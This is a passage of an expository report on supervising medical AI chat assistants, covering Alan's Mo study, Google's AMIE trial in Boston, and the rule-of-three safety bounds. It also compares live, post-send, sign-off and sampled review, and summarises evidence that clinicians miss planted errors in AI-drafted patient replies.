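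Fifty-three of the 474 patients did not answer the offer within 15 minutes, and 81 declined it. The other 340 started with Mo, and 298 of them finished. Alan's *Is AI ready for patients?*, a summary for the public, reports an uptake of 81% among patients who answered the offer. Uptake among all 474 patients who received it was 72%.

GPs rated 95% of the finished conversations good or excellent overall, and none dangerous overall. They graded accuracy separately, and flagged one conversation for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Of Mo's 1,265 messages, the GPs rated 45 (3.6%) as poor and hid three. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm. Alan wrote in its public summary that no conversation had raised safety concerns, "thanks to their supervision", which is hard to reconcile with the flagged conversation.

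These are good results for a supervised service, but the 95% comes from the doctors who ran it. Each conversation had one assigned GP, who supervised Mo, could correct it and then graded the outcome. The GPs did not grade the control conversations in the same way, so nobody knows how their own chats would have scored. The overall grades also leave out the 42 conversations that patients abandoned, and those patients may have lost interest, felt reassured or gone to hospital. Alan paid for the study, and five of its six authors were employees with stock options. These limits don't make the figures wrong, but the evidence would be much stronger if a second panel of doctors from outside the company had graded both groups without knowing which was which.

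The patients who finished a chat with Mo were young, with a mean age of 32.6. Three quarters were 36 or younger, and the oldest was 63. In its summary, Alan nevertheless called Mo "a universal solution" and listed seniors among the equally represented groups. The study contains almost no evidence about people in their seventies who take several medicines, and they make up a large part of a GP's usual work.

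Patients also rated their chats:

| Rating by patients | Offered Mo | GP only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.42 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 3.73 | 3.62 |
| Trust (out of 4) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Feeling heard and understood (out of 4) | 3.72 | 3.70 |

The differences in satisfaction and clarity were statistically significant, but small. Only 20% of patients gave ratings, including 17% of those offered Mo (about 80 people) and 24% of the controls (about 110). A modest difference in who responded could therefore explain the gap. The study also compared an AI followed by a GP with a GP alone. Some of the extra satisfaction may come from speed, since the typical wait for a reply was 0.2 minutes for patients offered Mo and 4.8 minutes for the controls.

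Patients can be highly satisfied with wrong advice. A patient who is told that her chest discomfort is only heartburn may well give five out of five, even if that is wrong. The human service also had faults. Six of the eight low-rated conversations were in the control group, and in one of them a doctor told a worried parent to ring the emergency services without asking further questions.

### What 298 conversations can rule out

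When nothing bad happens in a series of cases, the true rate could be zero or merely low. A simple calculation, the rule of three, gives a limit. If the true rate of some event is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small rates ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper 95% bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

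| Cases without an event | The true rate may still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 98 | 3% |
| 298 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

GPs judged none of Mo's 298 conversations dangerous overall, but the true rate of such conversations may still be as high as 1.0%. The Boston study of AMIE covered 98 conversations, so the upper bound is 3% for any kind of harm that its supervisors never saw. If one event has occurred, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. One of Mo's conversations contained potentially dangerous inaccuracies, so the upper bound for that kind of event is 1.6%.

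At the study's pace, Alan would have needed about seven months to collect 3,000 finished conversations and nearly six years to collect 30,000. Offering Mo to every eligible patient would have roughly halved those times.

The rule also gives too low a bound if reviewers miss any events. If Mo's GPs recognised only half of the dangerous conversations, the bound would be 2%. Without patient follow-up, the GPs could easily have missed some.

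The worst fault an assistant can have is missing emergencies, and most conversations cannot reveal it because they don't contain one. If one chat in a hundred conceals an emergency, which may be too high an estimate for patients with a mean age of 32, then 298 chats contain about three. An assistant that handles all three correctly could still be missing up to 63% of emergencies, by the same calculation. A low rate of danger per conversation may therefore reflect the patients' good health more than the assistant's quality. That rate could become much higher when the service opens the assistant to older people, even if the software doesn't change.

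This is why simulated emergencies stay useful after launch, when a real service may wait months for a few dozen heart attacks.

### The case for and against short windows

The most practical reason for a short window is staffing. Mo's 1,265 messages over 21 days come to about 60 a day, or four an hour across the whole team, on top of the doctors' other work. A service can promise a review within 15 minutes at that volume, but the promise becomes expensive to staff at ten times the volume and impossible to keep overnight if no doctor is awake.

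A short window also limits how many people are exposed to an undetected fault. If 1% of Mo's conversations had been dangerous, there would have been about three in three weeks, compared with about 50 in a year at the same pace. Three is still too many, but it is few enough for doctors to telephone each patient and review their care.

An end date also requires whoever wants to keep the assistant running to show results, rather than leaving it running until somebody finds the time to make a successful case for stopping it. A planned pause can serve the same purpose, as in Boston, where the AMIE team began with ten patients and then stopped to review them. However, a company that has told investors about its launch will be tempted to treat an unclear result as a pass when the deadline arrives, which is another reason to set the threshold beforehand.

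The main objection to short windows is that they miss rare harms, however carefully the doctors check. They also miss seasonal changes in illness, and Lizée and colleagues identify both weaknesses. Three weeks in early autumn include little influenza and no heatwave. A filter that works well for coughs in October may do worse in January, when many more patients write in with coughs and a few of them have pneumonia.

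People's behaviour also changes as they get used to the assistant. A GP who has approved hundreds of good messages may read the next one less carefully. Patients may come to trust the assistant more and tell it things they would once have taken to a doctor. These changes are unlikely to be visible in three weeks, and either could make the service less safe after the study has ended with good results.

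Some harms take longer to appear than the window lasts. An assistant might tell a man with a three-week cough to wait, and his doctors might find lung cancer the following spring. A service can keep following patients after the AI stops giving advice. For example, it could close the window after three weeks and contact every patient again after three months. The evaluation of Mo ended with the chat and left patients' later health to future studies.

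Results from successive short windows can also be combined. Ten windows of 300 conversations give the same bound as a single run of 3,000, provided the version, the patients and the reviewers' criteria stay the same. Developers rarely leave an LLM product unchanged for that long. They can still pool the results if they repeat a fixed set of tests after each change and restart the count when the change is large, but somebody has to judge what counts as large. For a first release to patients, the short window is clearly the better choice. Its weaknesses become serious only if the service stops studying the product when the window ends.

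### What Alan has done with Mo since

Mo's role has grown since the 2024 study, which excluded every conversation with a picture or document attached. A year later, Alan's *Researching AI products* described members sharing photographs of their skin and laboratory results with Mo, and reported that Mo was the source of 30% of the company's teleconsultation traffic. Hemmadi (2026), in *French upstart Alan wants to bring more AI to Canada’s health insurance*, reported that Mo also answers customer-service questions and that Alan will probably launch it in Canada in 2027.

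Mo's supervision has changed more than its scope. Alan's *Mo Beta Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), dated 13 March, describe Mo as an experimental service for adults in France. A separate AI now examines each of Mo's answers and determines whether a health professional needs to look at it.

| | Study, autumn 2024 | Terms of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 9 am to 11 pm | Day and night |
| Answers that clinicians review | All | Those that an AI flags, plus a random sample of about 0.5% |
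| Time for review | 15 minutes | Target of 15 minutes from 7 am to midnight, 3 hours overnight |
| Correcting a bad answer | The GP hides it and takes over the chat | The clinician has Mo send a correction, or phones the patient |
| Contact with a clinician | After every finished chat | By phone, if the patient's health requires it |

In 2024 Mo stood in for the opening part of a chat with a doctor. Alan now presents it as a source of information and guidance that can pass members on to a doctor but does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Many of its answers presumably concern reimbursements and need no doctor's review, but a person with chest discomfort can write to either version. If the woman with heartburn wrote at 2 am under the 2026 terms and the flagging AI detected the danger, a clinician would aim to read the exchange by 5 am. If the AI missed it, a clinician would review the exchange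 only if it came up in the random sample, which covers one answer in 200.

The 2024 study cannot justify this arrangement, because all its results came from a service in which doctors read everything. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of studies on AI in use, warns against citing very different kinds of studies as if they supported the same claims about deployment. Alan's home page, *Where insurance, care, and prevention finally work together*, comes close to doing this. It advertises a "24/7 AI medical assistant" with at least 95% good or excellent feedback from doctors, but elsewhere attributes a 95% rating to members.

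Alan may have good internal evidence for the change. By 2026 it had far more conversations to learn from than the 298 in the study, and it could have tested a flagging system against its doctors' earlier ratings. But the terms don't include the share of dangerous answers that the flagging AI misses, or the criteria Mo met before doctors stopped reading every message. Patients would learn more about the present service from that information than from the 95% figure.

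## How can clinicians oversee an AI that talks to patients?

Clinicians can watch an AI assistant's conversations live, review its messages after the patient has received them, or approve each message before it goes out. Alan now combines AI flagging with sampled review, in which clinicians check only some of the cases afterwards.

These arrangements differ in how long a mistake can affect a patient before somebody corrects it and in how much of a clinician's time each conversation takes.

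| Form of oversight | How long an error can stand | Harm it can prevent | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | Seconds or minutes, while the patient is still in the chat | Wrong or frightening advice, and missed questions if the supervisor asks them | The whole conversation |
| Review after sending | Until the review, plus the time it takes to reach the patient | Harm that takes hours or days to develop | A few minutes per conversation, at short notice |
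| Sign-off before sending | It never reaches the patient | Wrong advice and wrong prescriptions | Reading and editing every case, while the patient waits |
| Sampled review | Indefinitely, if the case is outside the sample | The same fault in later patients | As much as the service chooses |

Every row assumes that the clinician recognises the error.

### Live supervision in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most closely supervised of the live studies. Between April and November 2025, AMIE interviewed patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient had booked an urgent appointment and chatted with AMIE up to five days before it. AMIE asked about the problem and summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it. It then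 offered possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician.

The researchers chose low-risk patients, after clinic staff had ruled out emergencies. Participants had to be adults with a single complaint who were known to the practice, had English as their main language and used its online portal. They also needed a device other than a phone, such as a computer. The hospital's ethics board required the team to exclude patients with a known pregnancy. The team also excluded mental health complaints, because nobody had validated AMIE for them even in simulation. Participants were younger than the practice's usual urgent patients. Only 39% gave their age as 50 or older, whereas more than half of the usual urgent patients were over 60.

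The first ten patients formed a pilot. The team then paused recruitment, as planned, while hospital staff read the transcripts and other data to check that the supervision worked. Recruitment then resumed with no changes to the protocol.

During each chat, the patient shared their screen on a video call with a supervising doctor, who stayed out of sight. Seven specialists in internal medicine took turns in this role after safety training. They had to interrupt the chat in any of four situations:

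- they saw an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- the conversation with the AI was causing the patient significant distress
- they thought the conversation could lead to clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

When the chat ended, the supervisor debriefed the patient on the same call, answering their concerns and correcting any errors. The patient later saw a different clinician, who had received the transcript and a summary.

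Of the 140 people who agreed by phone to take part, 114 signed the consent form and started the process, and 100 completed a conversation. Of the 14 who started but did not complete one, seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and system failures stopped five. The other two turned out during the chat to have concerns that the study excluded, one about pregnancy and one about mental health. Two of the 100 then missed their appointments, leaving 98 for the analysis. The records of those two patients showed no harm from the missed visits.

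In both late exclusions, a research coordinator had screened the booking, but the reason on file did not match what the patient wanted to talk about. A scope filter that looks only at the booking would make the same mistake, so the filter has to keep checking as the patient reveals more.

### No safety stops, but some corrections

The supervisors never stopped a chat under the four criteria. This is reassuring, but the debrief made stops less necessary, because a supervisor who noticed a small error could let the chat continue and correct it a few minutes later, before the patient left the call. A service without a debrief would have to interrupt more often or leave more errors uncorrected.

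Supervisors did correct or add to some conversations, and the published counts differ. Brodeur and colleagues' preprint, released in March 2026, reports three remarks to patients:

- A supervisor asked further questions about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have.
- A supervisor made clear when the patient should seek emergency care.
- A supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that the patient's past surgery was still to come.

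*The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Press accounts of that version report one hallucination and five clarifications. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* describes the five as chats in which supervisors added missing clinical information. According to Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026), the hallucination was a past date that AMIE had placed in the future, so it is almost certainly the surgery error from the preprint. The preprint reported only two clarifications for the same patients, so the journal version most likely counts supervisors' comments more broadly, but this is a guess.

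The higher count of corrected or supplemented chats is safer for planning. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts it at "as many as six" of 98, or about one in 16. With so few chats, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 13%.

Most of these corrections concerned something AMIE had left out. A live supervisor can more easily fix omissions because the patient is still there to answer questions. A reviewer who reads the transcript the next morning can see that AMIE never asked about breathlessness, but has to phone the patient to find out.

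Some harm happens too quickly for even a live supervisor to prevent. Portfolio reports that one of the clarifications came after the patient had already read AMIE's mention of cancer as a possible diagnosis.

### AMIE's diagnoses and plans against the doctors'

Oversight is easier if the AI is usually right. To check AMIE's accuracy, the Boston team had three doctors who had not seen its output read each patient's record eight weeks after the visit and agree on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis, or something very close to it, was first on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 55 of 98 cases (56%), among the first three in 73 (about 75%) and among the first seven in 88 (90%).

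The reference standard was not independent of AMIE, however, because many treating clinicians had read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in this group. If a clinician adopts AMIE's suggestion of a viral infection and the patient recovers, "viral infection" is recorded as the final diagnosis, and AMIE is counted as correct whether or not it was.

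In the second check, three doctors from a panel of eight rated each case without knowing which diagnoses and management plans came from AMIE and which from the treating clinician. They guessed the source correctly 59% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance. Their ratings showed no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses (*p* = 0.6), or in the appropriateness (*p* = 0.1) or safety (*p* = 1.0) of the plans. The doctors rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical (*p* = 0.003) and more cost-effective (*p* = 0.004).

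A comparison of 98 low-risk cases can easily miss a real difference in safety, so the result does not show that AMIE's plans are as safe as a clinician's. The researchers hid AMIE's plans from patients and clinicians, so nobody acted on them, which amounts to a small silent run inside a live study. In many cases the clinician's plan also drew on AMIE's interview, so the comparison was partly between AMIE alone and a clinician helped by AMIE.

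Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, attribute the doctors' advantage partly to the medical record, which AMIE could not read. But according to Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ*, Adam Rodman, who helped lead the study, thinks that reasoning from one fairly short conversation limits invented facts, and that systems working through a whole record may produce more of them. If he is right, an assistant with access to the record may need more correction than the single hallucination in Boston suggests.

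### The clinician who had not read the transcript

As a further safeguard in Boston, the clinician at the appointment was supposed to read the conversation first. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of these they reported not having had a chance to read the transcript or summary. They therefore confirmed reading the material before only 44 of the 98 visits (45%).

If the hospital had relied on clinicians reading the transcripts to catch AMIE's errors, at least 16 patients would have gone into their appointments without anyone having checked what the AI told them. The appointment would still have protected them, since the clinician could take the history again. An advice chat without an appointment lacks that backup. A service that relies on clinicians to read transcripts needs to set aside time for it and record who opened each one.

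Clinicians had read the material for 44 visits. They found it helpful for preparing in 33 of these and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. The survey did not establish whether these changes were for the better. In interviews, several supervisors warned about diagnostic anchoring, where a clinician settles on the AI's first suggestion and stops looking for others.

The presence of doctors also makes the patients' favourable ratings harder to interpret. Patients filled in their main survey after the debrief, so a doctor had just answered their questions and corrected any errors. According to Portfolio, Rodman thinks none of the patients would have trusted the chatbot without a real doctor behind it. The ratings are good evidence about a chat followed by a conversation with a doctor, but little evidence of how patients would feel about AMIE by itself.

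### Review after sending

If clinicians review the AI's answers after they are sent, patients get them at once and clinicians have some flexibility about when to read them. Mo used this approach in 2024, with a 15-minute limit for review. Therabot, a mental health chatbot described by Brodeur and colleagues, was also reviewed this way. Its team monitored every response and contacted patients after an inappropriate one.

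Reviewing advice after the patient has received it works when a clinician can step in before serious harm occurs. If an assistant recommends ibuprofen to a man with failing kidneys, a GP who phones him 15 minutes later will usually be in time, because one tablet is much less dangerous than a week's course. Review protects patients less when the bad advice is to wait. For a patient having a heart attack, it would delay treatment by those 15 minutes plus however long the GP needs to reach her.

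Oversight takes a moderate amount of doctors' time. If a GP had needed one minute to read and rate each of Mo's 1,265 messages, and three minutes to grade each of the 298 finished chats and write to the patient, the work would have taken 36 hours over three weeks, or about seven minutes per finished chat. That may be less time than a GP would spend on the whole conversation, but it comes as interruptions throughout the day, each with a deadline.

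The deadline for reading messages makes this form of oversight hard to scale. When many patients are asking for help, unread messages build up and errors go uncorrected for longer. A service can prevent this by having the assistant stop accepting new conversations when the oldest unread message is, say, ten minutes old.

### Sign-off before sending

Clinicians already sign off on AI-drafted replies to patients. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports a study in which 7% of AI-drafted responses would have been unsafe if sent unedited. At that rate, a nurse handling 50 drafts a day would see three or four unsafe ones scattered among the rest.

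The approval step can take up the time that the AI was meant to save. A Dartmouth study covered by Patient Care Online (2026) suggests that AI drafts may take up doctors' time when they write to patients. The researchers had not yet measured editing time, so it is unclear how much time the drafts take up or whether it exceeds the time they save. A draft that needs heavy rewriting is worse than no draft, because the doctor has to read it first.

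Sign-off also delays good advice. If an assistant correctly drafts "call an ambulance now", waiting 40 minutes for approval endangers the patient. A sensible exception is to immediately send a fixed emergency message that clinicians wrote in advance, while the rest of the reply waits for approval. The drawback is that some patients will call an ambulance without needing one.

Google has tested a form of sign-off designed for whole conversations, called g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE). The AI takes the patient's history but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or advice about the individual case. A separate guardrail agent checks its messages for such advice. After the interview, a doctor reviews and edits a summary, possible diagnoses and a proposed plan, then decides what to tell the patient. The doctor does not have to be present during the chat and can review several cases in a row.

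In Boston, AMIE mentioned lymphoma to a patient. Under g-AMIE's rules, only the doctor would have seen that possibility, and the doctor would have decided whether and how to raise it with the patient.

In a randomised test with actors playing the patients, g-AMIE and three groups of clinicians (nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors) passed their cases to an overseeing doctor. According to a summary by Brodeur and colleagues, some of whom also worked on g-AMIE, the AI did better than all three groups at taking histories and proposing diagnoses and plans. The clinicians had to follow the same ban on giving advice as g-AMIE, which is not how they normally work, so the test probably understates their ability. Doctors spent less time overseeing g-AMIE than doctors in an earlier study spent on complete consultations. Comparing two simulated studies gives only weak evidence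 of time saved in a real clinic, where the overseeing doctor may need to phone the patient with further questions.

The weak point of sign-off is that the doctor approves a plan based on what the patient told the AI. The Oxford experiment with members of the public showed how much people leave out. If the summary is tidy but incomplete, even a careful doctor may approve a plan that doesn't suit the patient.

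### Sign-off in routine care

Some American health systems have a doctor talk to the patient as well as the AI. Care Connect, a virtual primary care service at Mass General Brigham, starts with an AI chat about the problem. The AI gives a doctor a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan, and the doctor then sees the patient by video and decides what to do. If the AI didn't ask whether a patient's discomfort gets worse on the stairs, the doctor still can. Because every patient still has a consultation with a doctor, any saving has to come from making that consultation shorter.

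Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual service in California, works in a similar way. Patients in a 2025 *Annals of Internal Medicine* study of the service began their urgent care visit in an app, where the AI assessed the case before a doctor made the final decision. Expert graders rated the AI's initial recommendations as optimal more often than the doctors' final ones. Brodeur and colleagues cautiously take the study as a sign that such a system could contribute to intake for virtual urgent care. They also note that it combined conventional machine-learning models with fixed rules, so its results may not carry over to an assistant built on an LLM. Dinerstein (2025), in *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*, questions who did the grading and what the final score left out.

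The result casts doubt on the assumption that a doctor's approval always improves the outcome. A doctor who overrules the AI may be correcting an error or introducing one. Doctors on a video call also learn things that never reach the written record, such as how ill a patient looks, and graders working from that record can't give them credit for it. Average scores for the AI and the doctors therefore don't settle whether the doctors' changes helped. It would be more useful to know how many of the AI's harmful recommendations the doctors stopped, and how many of its good ones they replaced with something worse.

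### Sampled review

Sampled review, in which clinicians read a sample of the conversations, is the cheapest form of oversight but does the least for a patient who gets wrong advice. The patient has usually acted on the advice by the time a clinician reads the conversation. Later patients benefit if the reviewer finds a fault and the developers fix it.

How many patients the fault affects first depends on the size of the sample. If clinicians review a random share *s* of answers, the chance that they have seen at least one of *n* faulty answers is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Setting this at 95% gives the number of times a fault can occur before reviewers will probably have met it:

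| Share of answers in the sample | Faulty answers before a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |

The first row matches the random sample in Alan's 2026 terms. A fault that occurred once a day could continue for more than a year and a half before that sample was likely to reveal it. Alan also uses an AI to flag answers for review, which will find some faults much sooner, but only the random sample can find faults that the flagging AI cannot detect.

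A service can find more serious errors with little extra work if clinicians review riskier conversations more often. They might read one in five conversations that mention chest, breathing or abdominal symptoms and one in 500 about reimbursements. They would still need to read some random cases from every category, because a patient with heart trouble may have written only about her stomach.

### Was it the oversight that kept patients safe?

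Reports of supervised studies tend to present a good safety record as evidence about the AI. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam write that the absence of safety stops is evidence of AMIE's conversational safety. Libnanews points out that removing the supervising doctor would change the conditions that produced the result. Both points are fair. We can use the three remarks in the preprint to guess roughly what would have happened to those patients without a supervisor.

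The patient who answered extra questions about a possible emergency was not having one, so leaving the questions out would have done no harm. The treating clinician could probably have corrected the wrong surgery date from the record. The patient who needed clearer instructions about emergency care is the most worrying of the three, because without the supervisor they could have waited up to five days for the appointment with vaguer instructions. That would have mattered only if the illness had got worse.

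So there is a good chance that nobody in this group would have come to serious harm without live supervision. That is largely because, before the chat began, staff had screened out emergencies, the study had excluded pregnancy and mental health cases, and every patient had an appointment within days. But if the AI had left out the same question about an emergency with a few hundred other patients, one of them might have had that emergency.

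The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the supervisors from that of AMIE or the careful selection. It took place at a single hospital, and Live Well News notes that Google's parent company paid for it.

Supervisors may also have missed gaps in AMIE's questions. The panel that later rated the 98 conversations found its questions about past illnesses inadequate in two cases, about family history in four and about medication in one. The numbers are small, and a missing family history rarely endangers anyone in the next five days, but an incomplete medication history can if a doctor relies on it when prescribing.

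Evidence on unsupervised AI comes from other systems and gives some reason to keep clinicians involved. Brodeur and colleagues note that Babylon, an earlier symptom checker that operated autonomously, raised concerns about misdiagnosis and harm. ChatGPT Health under-triaged some emergencies in a test, and Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, commenting on that test in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, called LLMs "least safe at the clinical extremes". The Boston study's selection rules excluded most such cases, so it could not show how AMIE or its supervisors would handle them.

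A service could measure the value of its oversight directly, without giving any patient unsupervised advice. It could keep the AI's unedited output, have outside doctors mark the dangerous errors, and count how many the supervising clinicians had caught before the patient could act. Once earlier stages had shown that both were reasonably safe, it could also randomly assign patients to live supervision or to review after the advice is sent.

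### Can a service staff it?

Live supervision cannot relieve a shortage of doctors if each conversation occupies one doctor throughout. The Boston practice had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, or roughly eight per working day. If every patient had talked to AMIE first, and each session had taken half an hour with setup and debrief, supervision would have taken about four hours of a doctor's time a day. Another clinician would still have had to see all eight patients. Supervisors also found that older patients often needed long sessions, because they typed slowly and had longer medication lists and more complicated histories. The study's patients were younger than a representative group, which would therefore have taken more time to supervise.

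One doctor could watch several chats at once. If only one chat in 16 needs the doctor to comment, a doctor watching four will seldom be needed in two at the same time. But a doctor reading four chats is more likely to miss that a question was never asked. A service would have to test this arrangement before relying on it, perhaps with simulated patients whose chats contain known omissions.

Clinicians cannot review every chat at the scale of consumer chatbots. Mount Sinai cites OpenAI's report that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its release. Spending one minute on each person would take clinicians more than 80,000 eight-hour shifts every day. A primary care service with a few hundred chats a day could review them all if it could afford the clinicians' time.

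A service can use different forms of oversight for different tasks. It could require sign-off for prescriptions, review chats about new symptoms within minutes and check only a sample of questions about opening hours. Hippocratic AI, whose agents talk to patients, limits risk by giving them only low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis and having them hand over to nurses. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam call live supervision "one paradigm" and point to later review by a doctor as an alternative. In a press release quoted by TechTarget, Peter Brodeur said the Boston results provide a foundation for trials to find out when "human-on-the-loop" arrangements may be appropriate. In these arrangements, a clinician monitors the AI and steps in when necessary instead of approving each step.

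Live supervision makes most sense as a temporary measure for a first release, when there are few chats and nobody yet knows how the assistant fails with real patients. Sign-off is the better permanent arrangement when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a new prescription, and the patient can safely wait. Review after sending suits less urgent advice during hours when doctors are on duty. The protection each method gives depends on whether clinicians still notice a bad message after reading hundreds of good ones.

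## Do clinicians catch the errors in AI drafts?

Much of the evidence on whether clinicians notice an AI's errors comes from doctors' and nurses' replies to patients' messages, where researchers can compare each AI draft with the reply the patient received. More than 100 health systems already use AI to help with these replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

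### How a draft reaches the inbox

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, used an LLM to draft replies to messages that patients sent through its online portal. One model sorted each message into general questions, test results, medicines or paperwork, and each group had its own written instructions. GPT-4 then received those instructions, the message and selected facts from the medical record, such as the patient's age, allergies, medication list and future appointments, and wrote a draft. The clinician saw the message and the draft, and chose to start from the draft or from a blank page. The software did not let clinicians send a draft straight away.

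The model cannot take account of a phone call or hospital letter that the software did not give it. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI replies with doctors' real ones, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). The drafts often missed clinical context, and Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, told Patient Care Online that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one".

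Estimates of how often drafts are wrong depend on what counts as an error. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of an automated checker on 1,570 real drafts from Stanford's health system. One version flagged 22% of the drafts and the other 20%. A physician then read 100 of the drafts and found at least one error in 57, but the researchers had deliberately included many flagged drafts in that sample, so 57% is not the general rate. They also counted replies that were too short or lacked empathy as errors, though these rarely endanger anyone.

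In a 2024 simulation by Shan Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and Mass General Brigham reports that 7% of the drafts were unsafe. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this figure covers drafts that physicians judged to carry a risk of severe harm or death. The model is now old and cancer patients are unusually vulnerable, so the rate in a family practice today could be quite different.

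### An experiment with planted errors

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area to answer 18 patient messages, each of which came with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a mistake in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

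In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, each doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the problem in a reply about a child. Between 35 and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits.

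Other doctors edited a faulty draft but left the error in. For each error, at least 13 doctors missed it and no more than nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have changed something else. A service that counts edited drafts as checked drafts will therefore overestimate how well its clinicians review them. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

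This was a small simulation, and doctors could catch more or fewer errors in practice. They may take less care when the patient is fictitious, or more care when researchers are watching. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, whereas a doctor working through a real inbox might read 50 drafts before reaching a dangerous one, and could be less alert by then. The experiment also had no comparison group answering the same messages without drafts. Doctors sometimes miss blood clots even without AI drafts, so the results cannot show how many of these misses the drafts caused.

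### Why clinicians accept bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested automation bias in 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

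The physicians with unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Use of the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

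The comparison group, however, received good advice, which raises scores. Part of the difference may come from missing out on that help and part from being misled, and separating the two would have required a third group without any AI. The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not fully protect the physicians who received it from bad advice.

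One likely cause of missed errors is a long run of correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment had no comparison group without the ten correct suggestions, so it is stronger evidence that wrong suggestions sway radiologists than that the initial run made them easier to sway. Biro and colleagues think something similar happened with their drafts, most of which were fine.

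Time pressure may make clinicians' errors with AI larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they changed a correct estimate to a wrong one. This happened about as often with and without time pressure, but the errors were larger when time was short. The numbers were too small for a formal statistical test. If the same is true of inbox drafts, a rushed nurse might accept bad ones no more often than usual but correct them less fully.

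Correcting a draft takes more work than sending it. A clinician can send a draft from the inbox with one click, but has to open another part of the record to check a dose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction required extra effort, and when they already had a favourable view of AI.

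Fluent writing is the most commonly mentioned reason that clinicians miss errors in AI drafts, but it has the weakest evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Reports from practice fit the idea. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes tools that write up consultations for British doctors. The notes read well, and busy clinicians missed errors when they looked them over quickly before signing off.

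### The man who did not have diabetes

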